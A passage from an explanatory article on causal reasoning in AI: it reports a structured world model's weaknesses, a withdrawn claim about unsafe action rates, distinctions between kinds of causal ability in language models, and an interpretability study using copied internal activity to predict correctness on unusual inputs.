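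The structured model did much worse when it had to learn its variables from the observations. It applied each action to one of its internal variables, but nothing in training made that variable correspond to the one the action set. On the 10-variable systems, its one-step predictions were nearly as accurate as the other models', so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have shown the problem.

Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that the structured model chose unsafe actions 36 times less often than a transformer. The original structured model had learned an empty causal graph in every run. The test checked only whether a model predicted that setting a variable changes that variable, and the unsafe values were outside the training range. When Madapathi moved them inside the range, the transformer's rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6% to 2.0%, so its earlier problem was a failure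 to extrapolate rather than a failure to model interventions.

The new results come from conditions that favor the structured model, because the simulated systems have the same form as the model and the actions have known targets. A robot with a camera would first have to identify the right variables, and the last row of the table shows what can happen if it picks the wrong ones.

### What language models know about causes

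A language model can have one kind of causal ability without another. Three in particular are easy to confuse:

- **Knowing causal facts.** A model may know that lemon juice prevents scurvy because many texts mention it.
- **Inferring causes from new data.** A model might have to work out from a table of patients whether an unfamiliar drug helps.
- **Predicting correctly under a new intervention.** In an example from Madapathi, a coding agent changes a database as requested, but the change removes a constraint that other services depend on. A good agent would foresee this before it acted.

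Much of the early debate was about whether success at the first showed anything about the other two. In 2023, Kıcıman and co-authors reported that language models had set new records on causal reasoning benchmarks, while Zečević and co-authors called the models "causal parrots" that may talk about causes without being causal. Richens and Everitt regarded the question as open in 2024. Language models were weak at formal questions about interventions and counterfactuals in CLadder and CounterBench, two older benchmarks that Madapathi cites. All these results describe models that newer ones have replaced, so they are not good evidence about the models of late 2026.

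The parrot argument is strongest for familiar facts, which a model can repeat from its training data, and weaker for invented cases. The hospital table in which treated patients recovered less often supports opposite conclusions, depending on how doctors assigned the drug and whether S came before or after it. A tester could give the drug a made-up name and ask about both versions. Since the numbers are identical, a model would have to use the causal information in the question to get both right.

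Even that would only test whether a model can make the inference when asked. A model might do the calculation correctly in an exam question but fail to account for confounding when it recommends a price based on a company's sales figures. To test the third ability, someone has to carry out or simulate the intervention and compare the result with the model's prediction.

Researchers can also apply causal methods to the language model itself. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unusual inputs. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sensible procedure is to check the price against each limit and then combine the two results.

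To find where the network stores such a result, researchers copy part of its internal activity from one prompt to another. If the answer changes as the procedure implies, that part of the activity is a cause of the answer. Huang and colleagues copied the same part of the activity from an unusual prompt, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, into ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then consistently gave the answer it had given to the unusual prompt, they predicted that this answer was correct.

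Across five tasks, some with several kinds of unusual input, this method improved the average score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or internal activity merely associated with correct answers. On ordinary inputs, the causal methods did only about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better, so their main advantage appeared when the inputs changed.

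In this study, causal features held up better than others under a realistic kind of shift, though these causes are inside the network and the result doesn't show that the model understands causes in the world. Nastl and Hardt found the reverse for features of people. One likely reason is that researchers can observe and set any variable in a network, whereas many causes of illness or unemployment are missing from the records. But the method requires a known procedure for the task, and researchers have identified only part of one for some of the more open-ended tasks.
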